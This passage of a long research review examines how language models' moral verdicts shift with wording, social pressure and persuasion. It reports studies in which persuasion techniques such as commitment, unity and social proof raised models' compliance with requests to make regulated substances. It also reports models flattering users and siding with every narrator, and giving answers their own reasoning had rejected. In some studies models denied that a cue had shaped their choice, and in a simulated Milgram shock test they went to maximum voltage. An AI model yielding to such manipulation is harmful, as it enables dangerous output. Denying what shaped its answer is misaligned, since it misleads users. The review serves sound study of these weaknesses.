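So the Claude models leaned towards a word more than towards disapproval. Using letters didn't remove every bias, since Haiku's preference for the last option was even stronger with letters (−0.57) than with words (−0.39). A small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, had very little pull towards "no" in English but strong pulls in German and Chinese. "No" means the same in all three languages, so Huang suspects the pull comes from how each word appeared in training. That would fit Wang and colleagues' experiment in which "chicken" came to trigger mathematical reasoning.

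Huang also measured each model's opinion by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. He asked in 24 equivalent ways, for example on a scale from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and with either "acceptable" or "right" in the question. On a scale from −1 to 1, a frontier model's rating of the same dilemma typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 between these versions, although its ratings of different dilemmas covered most of the scale. The models had fairly steady opinions, which the yes-or-no questions distorted.

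The two small open models did worse. Qwen's ratings of the same dilemma varied widely unless it reasoned before answering. Nemotron-3-Nano, from Nvidia, gave nearly the same rating to everything, so its consistency meant little. Both also had a real tendency to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.29 and +0.26), which none of the frontier models in the July version had. Huang acknowledges that two models are too few to draw conclusions about open models in general.

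A simple formula describes how a fixed push can matter a great deal in one case and hardly at all in another:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here p is the probability that the model endorses the act, θ is its opinion from the ratings, and m is the effect of the wording, which is positive in one version of the question and negative in the other. The number s is smaller for more decisive models, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With m = 0.10 and s = 0.16, which are close to Huang's estimates for Sonnet, changing the wording moves p from 35% to 65% if the model is exactly undecided (θ = 0), but only from 98.8% to 99.6% if it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8).

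On this account, the wording of a question determines the verdict only in close cases. Verdicts on plain cases of harm should therefore survive rewording, but this is an extrapolation, because all of Huang's dilemmas are contested.

In November Huang released a much larger version, covering ten frontier models and 1.35 million trials, and the results were less consistent. Several of the newest models seemed to have no bias when he reversed the question, but his test with letters showed a bias toward one verdict, presumably hidden until then by an opposite bias from the words. The largest verdict bias, +0.42, was in GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning switched off. It also depended on the wording: when Huang reworded the entire question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", it shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13 and was no longer clearly different from zero.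 Switching reasoning on changed the models' biases but did not remove them.

Models were most coherent when they could answer freely. When asked to state a decision in their own words, they did so 97.5% of the time, and their decisions agreed well with their ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and gets a few paragraphs back may be less exposed to these biases than Cheung and colleagues' percentages suggest. But software often needs a yes or a no. If a company has a model decide whether a message is safe to send, and its software acts only on the yes or no, the model's coherence in free answers doesn't help.

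Given Huang's results, the comparison of base and chat models has two possible explanations. Chat training might have taught Llama to disapprove of more things, or it might only have made Llama more likely to answer "no". The results don't overturn the comparison itself, because the models in his main experiments were all assistants.

### Changing who tells the story

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) changed the story itself, whereas the experiments above all changed the question or the answer format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole?, had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite them in various ways, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault. The models could blame the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or say they needed more information.

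Some rewrites made a trivial change, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, and these changed the verdict 7.5% of the time. Verdicts also changed in 4% to 13% of cases when the models judged the same post again, so trivial edits had little or no effect of their own. A model that went only by similarity of wording might change its verdict more often.

Other rewrites kept the events but changed the point of view. One version told the story in the third person, about "the main person". Another stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" Verdicts changed 24.3% of the time. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict survived the trivial edits but changed with the point of view. (Short persuasive additions, such as a claim that friends agreed with the narrator, also shifted blame.)

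This is less clearly manipulation than the roommate case. People usually leave out embarrassing details when they describe their own quarrels, and a sensible listener allows for that. A third-person account gives less reason for suspicion, so the same events can reasonably be judged differently depending on who reports them, even though two reviewers agreed that all 100 rewrites they checked preserved the central conflict. The rewrites also removed signs that a story came from this forum, whose usual verdicts a model may have learned. The 24.3% figure therefore reflects both of these influences as well as any plain error.

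Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In one arrangement, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict. In another, they moved the instructions into the system message, which developers use to set up an assistant. The two verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. When they added a third arrangement, in which they gave the model the story without instructions, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases.

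These two figures probably exaggerate the problem. The sample for this test contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including "no one at fault", which was the kind most likely to change. In the third arrangement, another model sorted free-form advice into the five categories, and two human readers doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

The unstable verdicts were mostly in the ambiguous cases, as Huang's formula would predict. The less consistently a model judged the original post, the more often a rewrite changed its verdict (correlations between 0.37 and 0.71, depending on the model). People are also easier to sway on questions they find hard.

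### What a consistent answer can establish

In a 2026 Nature article, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished moral performance, the ability to give morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model that tells you to leave the call because your roommate may be in danger shows competence if the danger led to the advice, but only performance if it gave the advice because advice columns usually side with roommates.

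Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethics of language models and found that the papers focused mainly on whether a model's answers match people's. A model can score well on such a test without understanding, because it may reproduce moral reasoning it has read, and the output alone may look the same as if it understood. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

Consistency tests are somewhat more informative, because they check whether things that shouldn't matter affect the answer. When Llama's chat version reverses its advice about the roommate's trouble because someone asked "Do you stay?" instead of "Do you leave?", it shows a failure of competence on that occasion, even if the advice looked good each time.

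A model whose verdicts change with the wording may still have some competence. Huang calculates that the framing of Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas shifted people's choices by about 12 percentage points, though in no consistent direction, and few would conclude that people cannot weigh reasons. When there are good reasons on both sides, something small can tip the decision. Step 4 of the argument is that a model cannot tell a good reason from a manipulative one. Changed verdicts on close calls are much weaker evidence for that than reversals on clear cases would be.

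Giving the same verdict under every rewording is weaker evidence of understanding than changing the verdict is of its absence. A three-line program that always recommended helping the roommate would be consistent across every rewording in this section without understanding anything. But it could not respond to a change in the facts. If the roommate's serious problem is a missing phone charger and the person on the call is guiding a stranger through resuscitation, the right advice is to stay on the line, but the program would still recommend hanging up.

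## Social pressure towards right and wrong answers

A model that ignores all pressure can't be corrected, so a test of discernment has to check whether a model yields more to good corrections than to bad ones.

Many experiments can't show whether a model distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, because they push it in only one direction. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) argued with six assistants about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, always for the wrong answer. After further training on examples of such arguments, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time. It may have learned to recognise bad arguments, or just to keep its answer whatever the argument.

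### Notes that cite experts and majorities

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) pressured nine models toward both right and wrong answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, four Llama models, two Qwen models and one Mistral model. They preceded each question with a note endorsing one of the two possible answers. Some notes cited experts, and others cited a majority of respondents. The strongest expert note said that award-winning authorities had definitively settled on that answer. None of the notes gave a reason for the answer.

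The 1,000 factual questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Kim and Flanigan chose MMLU questions from the humanities and social sciences to stay close to the topics of the moral questions. The 2,000 moral questions came from ETHICS, the benchmark of clear-cut cases on which GPT-3 did poorly, and covered commonsense morality, duties, justice and virtue. Every question had two options, A and B, and each was right half the time. For moral questions, "right" meant the benchmark's label, which Kim and Flanigan use as a reference point, not as moral truth.

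They measured the share of right answers that a model abandons when a note endorses the wrong option (the harmful rate) and the share of wrong answers that it corrects when a note endorses the right one (the beneficial rate). The beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate is above 1 if the model yields more to good corrections than to bad ones.

One of the moral questions is about staying up late to help your boss. In a published excerpt, a model first gave the benchmark's answer, then switched to option A after being shown a note that most people chose it. Its stated reason was that such help is "commonly accepted in professional settings". The benchmark's answer must have been B, presumably that staying up was wrong in the circumstances.

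With the strongest majority note endorsing the opposite answer and no written reasoning, the nine models abandoned 34.3% of their right moral answers and 34.6% of their wrong ones, so wrong answers were 1.01 times as likely to change as right ones. On factual questions, such as whether turning up the volume changes a sound's frequency, the strongest expert note overturned 32.8% of right answers and 44.1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.35.

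The table combines both kinds of note at full strength, in per cent.

| Model | Factual, harmful | Factual, beneficial | Moral, harmful | Moral, beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.4 | 48.3 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.3 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.3 | 21.7 | 43.4 | 44.5 |
| Mean of all nine | 31.8 | 40.2 | 37.1 | 36.8 |

The models' ratios averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. A few strong models raised the factual average considerably, and three of the nine had factual ratios below 1. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models are "direction-blind" on moral questions, following good and bad pressure alike.

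### Moral answers no better than a coin toss

That conclusion is doubtful because the models' moral answers were almost unrelated to the benchmark's labels. Without any note, the nine models matched the labels 50.3% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time. In both cases that Kim and Flanigan count, the model sees a note endorsing the option it didn't choose, and only the label determines whether a switch counts as harmful or beneficial. If the labels are unrelated to the models' answers, they divide the switches at random, so the two rates will be about equal however discerning the models are.

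Such low accuracy on clear-cut cases is strange. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, reports that GPT-4o got 94% of commonsense moral questions right. Even if it had guessed on the other three kinds of question, its average would have been about 61%. Some parts of ETHICS may be at fault, since *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also reports chance-level scores on duties and justice. But the same paper reports 71% on commonsense morality. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1-8B, one of Kim and Flanigan's nine models, scored 65% or 86% on commonsense morality, depending on how the researchers drew out its judgements.

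By Kim and Flanigan's counts, at least seven of the nine models also gave the same answer to about two-thirds of the moral questions, compared with the 18% expected if each model had chosen at random. Yet on the questions where at least seven agreed, the answers matched the labels just 51% of the time. Perhaps the models shared a habit, such as preferring option A, or some labels no longer fitted the options after the questions were converted to a two-option format. Either would explain the equal rates even if the models were sensitive to moral reasons.

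The factual results don't have this problem, but a ratio above 1 doesn't show that a model can judge a note. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that whether an answer changes depends on how firmly the model held it as well as on how hard the suggestion pushes. They measure firmness as a lead:

lead = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

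With two options, the model switches its answer when a suggestion pushes that answer's lead below zero. Suppose a model gives a right answer to one question a probability of 0.95, for a lead of 2.94, and a wrong answer to another a probability of 0.60, for a lead of 0.41. Notes that reduce each lead by 1 have the same influence, but they correct the wrong answer and don't change the right one. GPT-4o's factual ratio of 3.26 may therefore mean only that it is more confident in its answers when they are right. That is useful protection, but the notes didn't test whether the model can tell a good reason from a manipulative one, the ability it lacks according to step 4, because neither the helpful notes nor the misleading ones contained a reason.

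Kim and Flanigan had the models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge 250 factual cases in which a model had given the answer suggested by a misleading note. It judged that in 35% of them, the model had reasoned to the right answer and then given the note's answer anyway. In the question about sound, one model wrote that volume changes the amplitude of the wave and not its frequency, concluded that option B was incorrect, and answered B. It evidently had the relevant knowledge, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain its mistake well.

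Writing out reasons did not protect the models on moral questions either. The harmful rate rose from 37.1% to 50.7%, and the beneficial rate rose by a similar amount. An instruction not to conform to outside consensus reduced both rates to about 17%.

### The same cue pointed both ways

Researchers can also test pressure in both directions without deciding which answer is right. The main task in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) was for models to choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had one to ten members each and differed in age, gender, wealth, nationality or handedness. The models answered each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue favouring the other. The cues included a user's stated preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result,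 and three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved. The researchers tested five model families, with and without reasoning.

Testing a cue in only one direction can be misleading. Given a choice between saving five young people and six old people, DeepSeek with reasoning normally saved the larger group. When a cue favoured the young, it saved them in five of eight runs, which alone would suggest that it follows the cue. But when the cue favoured the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs.

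On average, cues shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points in the main task and by 17.7 on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Repeating the questions without a cue shifted choices by less than two points. In many cases, a model had no detectable preference between the groups without a cue. In 44.4% of these cases in the main task and 39.3% on BBQ, the model responded clearly more strongly to cues in one direction than in the other, a bias that testing only the neutral question would miss.

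Some cues backfired, moving choices away from the group they favoured. This happened in 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the main task and 10.5% on BBQ, but hardly ever on a test of everyday dilemmas. Many of these cases came from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for which about three-quarters of the significant effects backfired in both tasks.

In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to choose between emergency patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community and patients arriving on foot from a bus station. It chose the ambulance patients 53% of the time, but only 12% of the time when the prompt said that the chief of emergency medicine preferred them. When the prompt said that the chief preferred the bus-station patients, the model chose them 81% of the time, up from 47%.

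Someone could exploit backfiring to manipulate a model, even though it may look like good judgement. Blandfort and colleagues often found objections to discrimination in the written reasoning of models that backfired, and a chief doctor's preference for patients with private ambulances does deserve suspicion. But in a pilot about visa applications, GPT-5.2 became less likely to choose applicants from whichever religious group the office had supposedly favoured in the past. Its choice of Christian applicants fell from 89% to 11% when it was told that the office had usually put them first, and rose to 98% when it was told the same about Muslim applicants. Anyone who knew this could get the result they wanted by recommending the opposite. Asking the model might not reveal the manipulation, because in 78% of the backfires that the researchers followed up, the model identified the cue but denied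 that it had affected the choice.

The models came closest to discernment on BBQ. Without a cue, they linked negative traits to poorer people 68% of the time, and cues moved them away from this stereotype more easily than towards it. Training against discrimination could produce that result whether or not the model understands why stereotypes do harm.

Reasoning changed which cues worked. In the main task, it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by about 65% on average, but it changed their effect much less on BBQ. In both tasks, it more than tripled the effect of the three worked examples. The models often treated these examples as clues to a hidden rule, which led one model to look for reasons why right-handed people's lives might be worth more.

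### Training a model to argue well

If models give in to pressure because they reason badly about morality, teaching them to argue better should help. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training a small Gemma assistant on 156 dilemmas from four classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*. A logic program had checked the encoded version of each dilemma to confirm that no action could satisfy both duties. The model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for those it judged better argued.

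The researchers measured moral sycophancy by giving the model each party's account of the same quarrel. A model that tells both parties they are not at fault is siding with whoever is speaking. The researchers also measured how often the model accepted a questionable assumption in a request for advice, such as that the user's sister is "overreacting". The last column shows results for the original model with four chosen examples in its prompt and no extra training.

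| Measure, % | Before training | After training | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |

Training made the model hedge less and write "must" and "should" more often, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. But it sided with both narrators almost as often as before, and it got slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. A larger Gemma model's scores for the same answers also showed more acceptance of the user's framing after training, although the two models often disagreed about individual answers. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the easiest premise to use, which is the one the user supplied.

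The result with the four examples is more useful for step 3. The examples reduced moral sycophancy by almost 19 percentage points without changing any of the model's parameters, while random examples didn't reduce it. The original model could therefore often avoid siding with both parties, but didn't do so by default. Some of the improvement may have come from the model blaming people more readily, which would lower the score even if it understood the quarrel no better. The examples also made the model much more likely to accept the user's framing, so they didn't make it more independent in general.

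### Pleasing, doubting and deferring

None of the three studies shows that predicting text causes this behaviour, because none reports testing a base model. The model that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call "Base" is an assistant that had already been instruction-tuned. The studies' designs also allow explanations other than a lack of understanding.

The most popular of these explanations is sycophancy learned in post-training. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, and a model trained on their preferences may learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives that agreement increases if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the highest-rated answers that the model could already give. This explanation fits the model that sided with both narrators. It fits Kim and Flanigan's notes less well, because the notes cited experts and majorities rather than the user's own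 opinion, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 moved away from what a cue favoured.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through their training and found that preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Instruction tuning had a larger effect on how the models answered people asking for advice, raising scores for flattery and indirectness from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%. Other companies' assistants had written much of the instruction data, so human ratings may still have contributed indirectly. The base models' moral verdicts were uninformative. Whatever the story, one model cleared almost every narrator and another blamed almost every narrator.

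Yao and colleagues obtained clearer results from base models, though only on factual questions. Placing a wrong claim before the question made every base model they tested more likely to choose that answer. A professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong, so the models had learned something about credibility from text alone. But a sentence that mentioned an answer without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's claim. Trusting a professor can be reasonable, but a mention gives no reason to choose an answer, so this part of the effect shows that pretraining itself leaves models open to manipulation.

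Giving in during a conversation came mainly from post-training. After a model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that they could test usually kept their answers. The released assistants dropped more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. (Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way more often, but their rebuttals named a wrong answer and often cited an invented expert or paper.)

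Uncertainty is another possible explanation, since a model that is unsure of its answer has good reason to consider a suggestion. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven assistants the same factual questions 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied. They then suggested a randomly chosen wrong option that the model hadn't seen. Across four sets of questions, models switched on average 30% to 40% of the time when their answers had varied, and 10% to 29% of the time when they had given the same answer every time. Uncertainty therefore explains only part of the yielding.

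The evidence is weaker for moral questions. Kim and Flanigan had figures for seven models, in which misleading notes overturned 41% of the matching moral answers that a model had given with a probability above 0.9. But Yao and colleagues found that post-trained models are often that confident when they are wrong, so a model that gives such a high probability may still be in doubt.

Reasonable deference is the hardest explanation to rule out. Someone who knows nothing about wine might follow an expert's note equally often whether the expert was right or wrong, which would give a ratio of 1. Kim and Flanigan's models had no way of knowing that half the notes were misleading. But deference can't justify every shift that Blandfort and colleagues found, because a user's happiness isn't evidence about whose life to save.

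Researchers could test step 4 directly by varying the quality of the reasons. Using the example of the child in the parked car, they could tell a base model and its assistant version that the child is safe because the air conditioning is on and a grandparent is in the next seat. In a second message, equally long and confident, they would instead give as reasons that the car is new and the grandparent chose the colour. If either model moved just as far towards "safe" after both messages, it would be failing to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

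## Seven persuasion techniques tried on three commercial models

Kim and Flanigan's notes and Blandfort and colleagues' cues changed which answer a model chose. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persuasion can also get a model to provide something it should withhold. One of the researchers, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, wrote *Influence*, which sorts common persuasion techniques into seven principles.

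### Matched requests

The team tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and type of prompt:

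3 × 6 × 7 × 2 × 500 = 126,000

Another language model rated each answer as a refusal, a partial answer that left out key details, or a full answer with specifics such as quantities. Its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with two people's ratings. The compliance rates include partial answers (Dolan, 2026, *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*), so they overstate how often a model gave full instructions.

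Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

| Principle | What it draws on | Control, % | Persuasion, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deference to experts | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | Consistency with an earlier yes | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | Goodwill towards people who praise us | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | Fear of missing a chance | 54 | 63 |
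| Social proof | Doing what others do | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | Loyalty to family or group | 23 | 45 |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these figures, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the appeal.

The rates in the control column also vary, from 19% to 57%, although every row used the same models and substances. Each principle had its own control prompt, which placed the request in a different setting. A change of setting could therefore shift compliance by 38 points without any persuasion, slightly more than the largest persuasion effect in the table. Some settings may have made the request look more legitimate, but the models were evidently sensitive to more than social pressure.

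Most of the persuasive cues count as manipulation under the definition used here. An expert's request might be weak evidence of a legitimate purpose, but praise and family ties are irrelevant to what a substance could do to the person who takes it.

Attempts at persuasion can still fail, despite the 21 increases. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates plummet when newer models detect a tactic, so the team had to make some of its appeals less obvious. In testing, one model's written reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it. Because the researchers adapted their wording to the models, their results are better evidence of what a persistent persuader can achieve than of what an ordinary user would achieve on a first attempt.

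They also chose the six substances from those that models neither always refused nor always helped with. On such requests a small push can have a large effect, as Huang's formula for close cases predicts. One way to allow for this is to use odds, the chance of compliance divided by the chance of refusal:

odds without persuasion = 35.3 / 64.7 = 0.55

odds with persuasion = 51.3 / 48.7 = 1.05

On average, persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9. If it did the same for a request that a model grants 1% of the time, the rate would rise to only about 2%. But individual effects can be much larger. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that an appeal to unity raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one substance from 6% to 66%, which multiplies the odds by about 30. The study doesn't establish how well persuasion works on requests that models almost always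 refuse.

In the team's pilot, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), the same seven principles raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. The smaller effect in 2026 isn't a good measure of safety progress, because the pilot used an older model that doesn't reason before answering and included requests for a mild insult. Meincke and colleagues infer from the newer results that the weakness lies beneath the models' explicit reasoning. However, the main study kept reasoning on throughout, so it can't show how much difference reasoning made.

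### Learning from people who give way

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their preferred explanation is that a model trained to predict human text learns the social patterns in it, such as people deferring to experts, returning favours, sticking to what they have agreed to and going easy on members of their own group. Human raters then strengthen these patterns by rewarding polite and cooperative answers.

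If this explanation is right, training models to predict text does make them easier to manipulate, but not for the reason given in steps 2 to 4. The models would give in to persuasion because they had learned, quite accurately, how people respond to pressure. Grounding their words more firmly in the world would not remove that tendency.

Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan about an observation that fits this explanation. Telling a model that a survey of people had recommended doing something made the model more likely to do it, while a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing contains many examples of people following other people and very few of people following a survey of AIs. But a model that treated people's opinions as better evidence than AIs' would respond the same way.

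The larger gap is that the study included no base model. All three models had been through post-training, so their behaviour can't show how much of the effect comes from training on text alone. Researchers could test this with an open model available in base and assistant versions, by having the base version write a chemist's reply to a persuasive letter and to its matched control. They would need the control because even a polite introduction can change a base model's answers completely. If the persuasive letter increased compliance only in the assistant version, human writing would not be enough to explain the effect.

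### Asking for too much first

If models copy people's responses to persuasion, a technique that works on people should generally work on models too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested this with the door-in-the-face technique, which Meincke and colleagues had left out. The persuader makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then asks for something smaller.

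Cialdini and his colleagues introduced the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. They asked students at an American university to take a group of young delinquents on a two-hour trip to the zoo, and 16.7% agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After turning that down, 50.0% agreed to the zoo trip. About 45 years later, Oliver Genschow and his team made the same requests of 410 people in Cologne and found almost the same pattern. He describes the results in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

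Most studies have found a smaller effect. Jordan cites a pooled estimate in which the technique multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.46, which would raise 16.7% to only about 23%. University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) describes research that found the technique was much better at getting people to promise money than at getting them to hand it over. This gap doesn't exist when someone asks a chatbot for text, because the chatbot fulfils the request by writing the answer.

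Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of real institution. Models often decline to give such opinions. In some conversations, the model first refused a larger request for a complete ranking, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult for anyone who disagreed. In others, it first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic or refused a large request about something else. The table shows how often each model answered the smaller question, in per cent.

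| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
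| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Door-in-the-face worked on the first four models, made no clear difference to the next two and backfired on the last three. It didn't clearly work on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, the three models that Meincke and colleagues had persuaded with all seven principles. The two studies used very different requests, which may explain part of the contrast.

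Answering a harmless question first also made every model less likely to answer the sensitive one. Meincke and colleagues' commitment prompts had the opposite effect, but there the earlier exchange was a milder version of the forbidden request. Jordan notes that the model's agreement in that exchange was scripted, so the model hadn't produced it itself. It may have continued in the manner of the obliging assistant in the script, much as a base model continues a character.

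One part of the human pattern appeared in all nine models. They answered the smaller question more often after refusing the larger version of it than after refusing an unrelated request, by between 0.7 and 22.8 points. The effect of the unrelated refusal itself varied. It made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing to answer the next question and made five other models clearly less willing.

This is a problem for the idea that models pick up their weaknesses directly from human writing. The companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a habit learned from it should not make the same technique help with one company's best models and backfire with another's. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause. Door-in-the-face also backfires on people when the opening request is outrageous, and a demand to insult everyone who disagrees may qualify, but that would not explain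 the gains on Anthropic's models. The idea could still be right if human writing supplies many possible responses and post-training selects among them, but it would no longer predict which techniques work on a given model.

Jordan also tried the technique on requests that models had refused in public safety tests, and it didn't significantly increase compliance in any model. Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to comply with these requests. Most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan suggests that a model tends to avoid contradicting its own refusal. It can still offer an opinion after declining to declare an objective ranking, but it would contradict itself if it wrote shorter instructions after declining to write any.

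Jordan also had 265 of the refused requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the topic instead of something usable, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. An explanation is usually less dangerous than a working script, so the change is a good reason to answer. The result therefore counts against the claim in step 4 that models can't distinguish good reasons from manipulative ones. The evidence is incomplete because Jordan didn't test rewrites that changed the wording but still asked for something usable. The test also left out the most harmful requests.

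### People with bodies give way too

The students who were asked about the zoo had lifelong experience of children, outings and tiredness, yet three times as many agreed when they had first turned down a larger favour. A lack of contact with the world doesn't explain their answers, so yielding to a technique is poor evidence that a language model doesn't understand what it is agreeing to.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which began in 1961, are a closer comparison than a trip to the zoo, which harms nobody. Volunteers believed they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer and to increase the voltage every time. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that in the first version, all 40 participants went to at least 300 volts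 and 26 continued to the maximum of 450.

Each participant in the 1960s experiment had felt a sample shock of 45 volts before starting, so they knew what a shock felt like. Most of them still obeyed, like the restaurant managers who obeyed a caller posing as a police officer. More recently, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shortened version in Poland that stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people continued to the end.

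Some historians of psychology doubt that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed they were hurting the man receiving the shocks gave weaker shocks on average than other participants did. Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, 2019).

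If Perry is right, some participants obeyed because they doubted the harm was real, which is a different failure from giving in to pressure. But participants answered the questionnaires after the experiment, when those who had obeyed had a motive to say they had seen through it. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris reply that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief, and that many participants were visibly distressed. Disbelief probably explains some of the obedience, but not all of it.

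Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, and his team ran the same test on language models. He describes the results in a CTech interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. The team put four models in the role of the volunteer, and the models went to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. When asked afterwards, they rated stronger shocks as less moral than weaker ones, so they tracked how severe the shocks were but didn't act on it.

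The models' results are less comparable to people's than the similar percentages suggest. When a model refused, saying it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human, which invites it to play a part. Milgram's experiment is also among the most famous in psychology. The models' training data surely includes many accounts of it in which most people obey, so the models may have been continuing a familiar story.

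Nobody yet knows whether models are easier to persuade than people. Meincke and colleagues' 51.3% can't be compared with a human figure, because nobody has sent the same matched requests to people who work under the same rules and see only text. Schneier and Raghavan may still be right that models are far more gullible. The human experiments refute the narrower idea that understanding harm well is enough to make someone resist persuasion.

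### How near the victim is

A defender of the argument can reply that people resist more when the harm is vivid, and that a text-only system lacks that vividness. Milgram's own variations support the claim about people. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of these variations, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed to the end. The table gives some of its figures.

| Variation | Obeyed to the end |
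|---|---|
| Victim in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Victim in the next room, cries audible | 25 of 40 |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Victim is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other volunteers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
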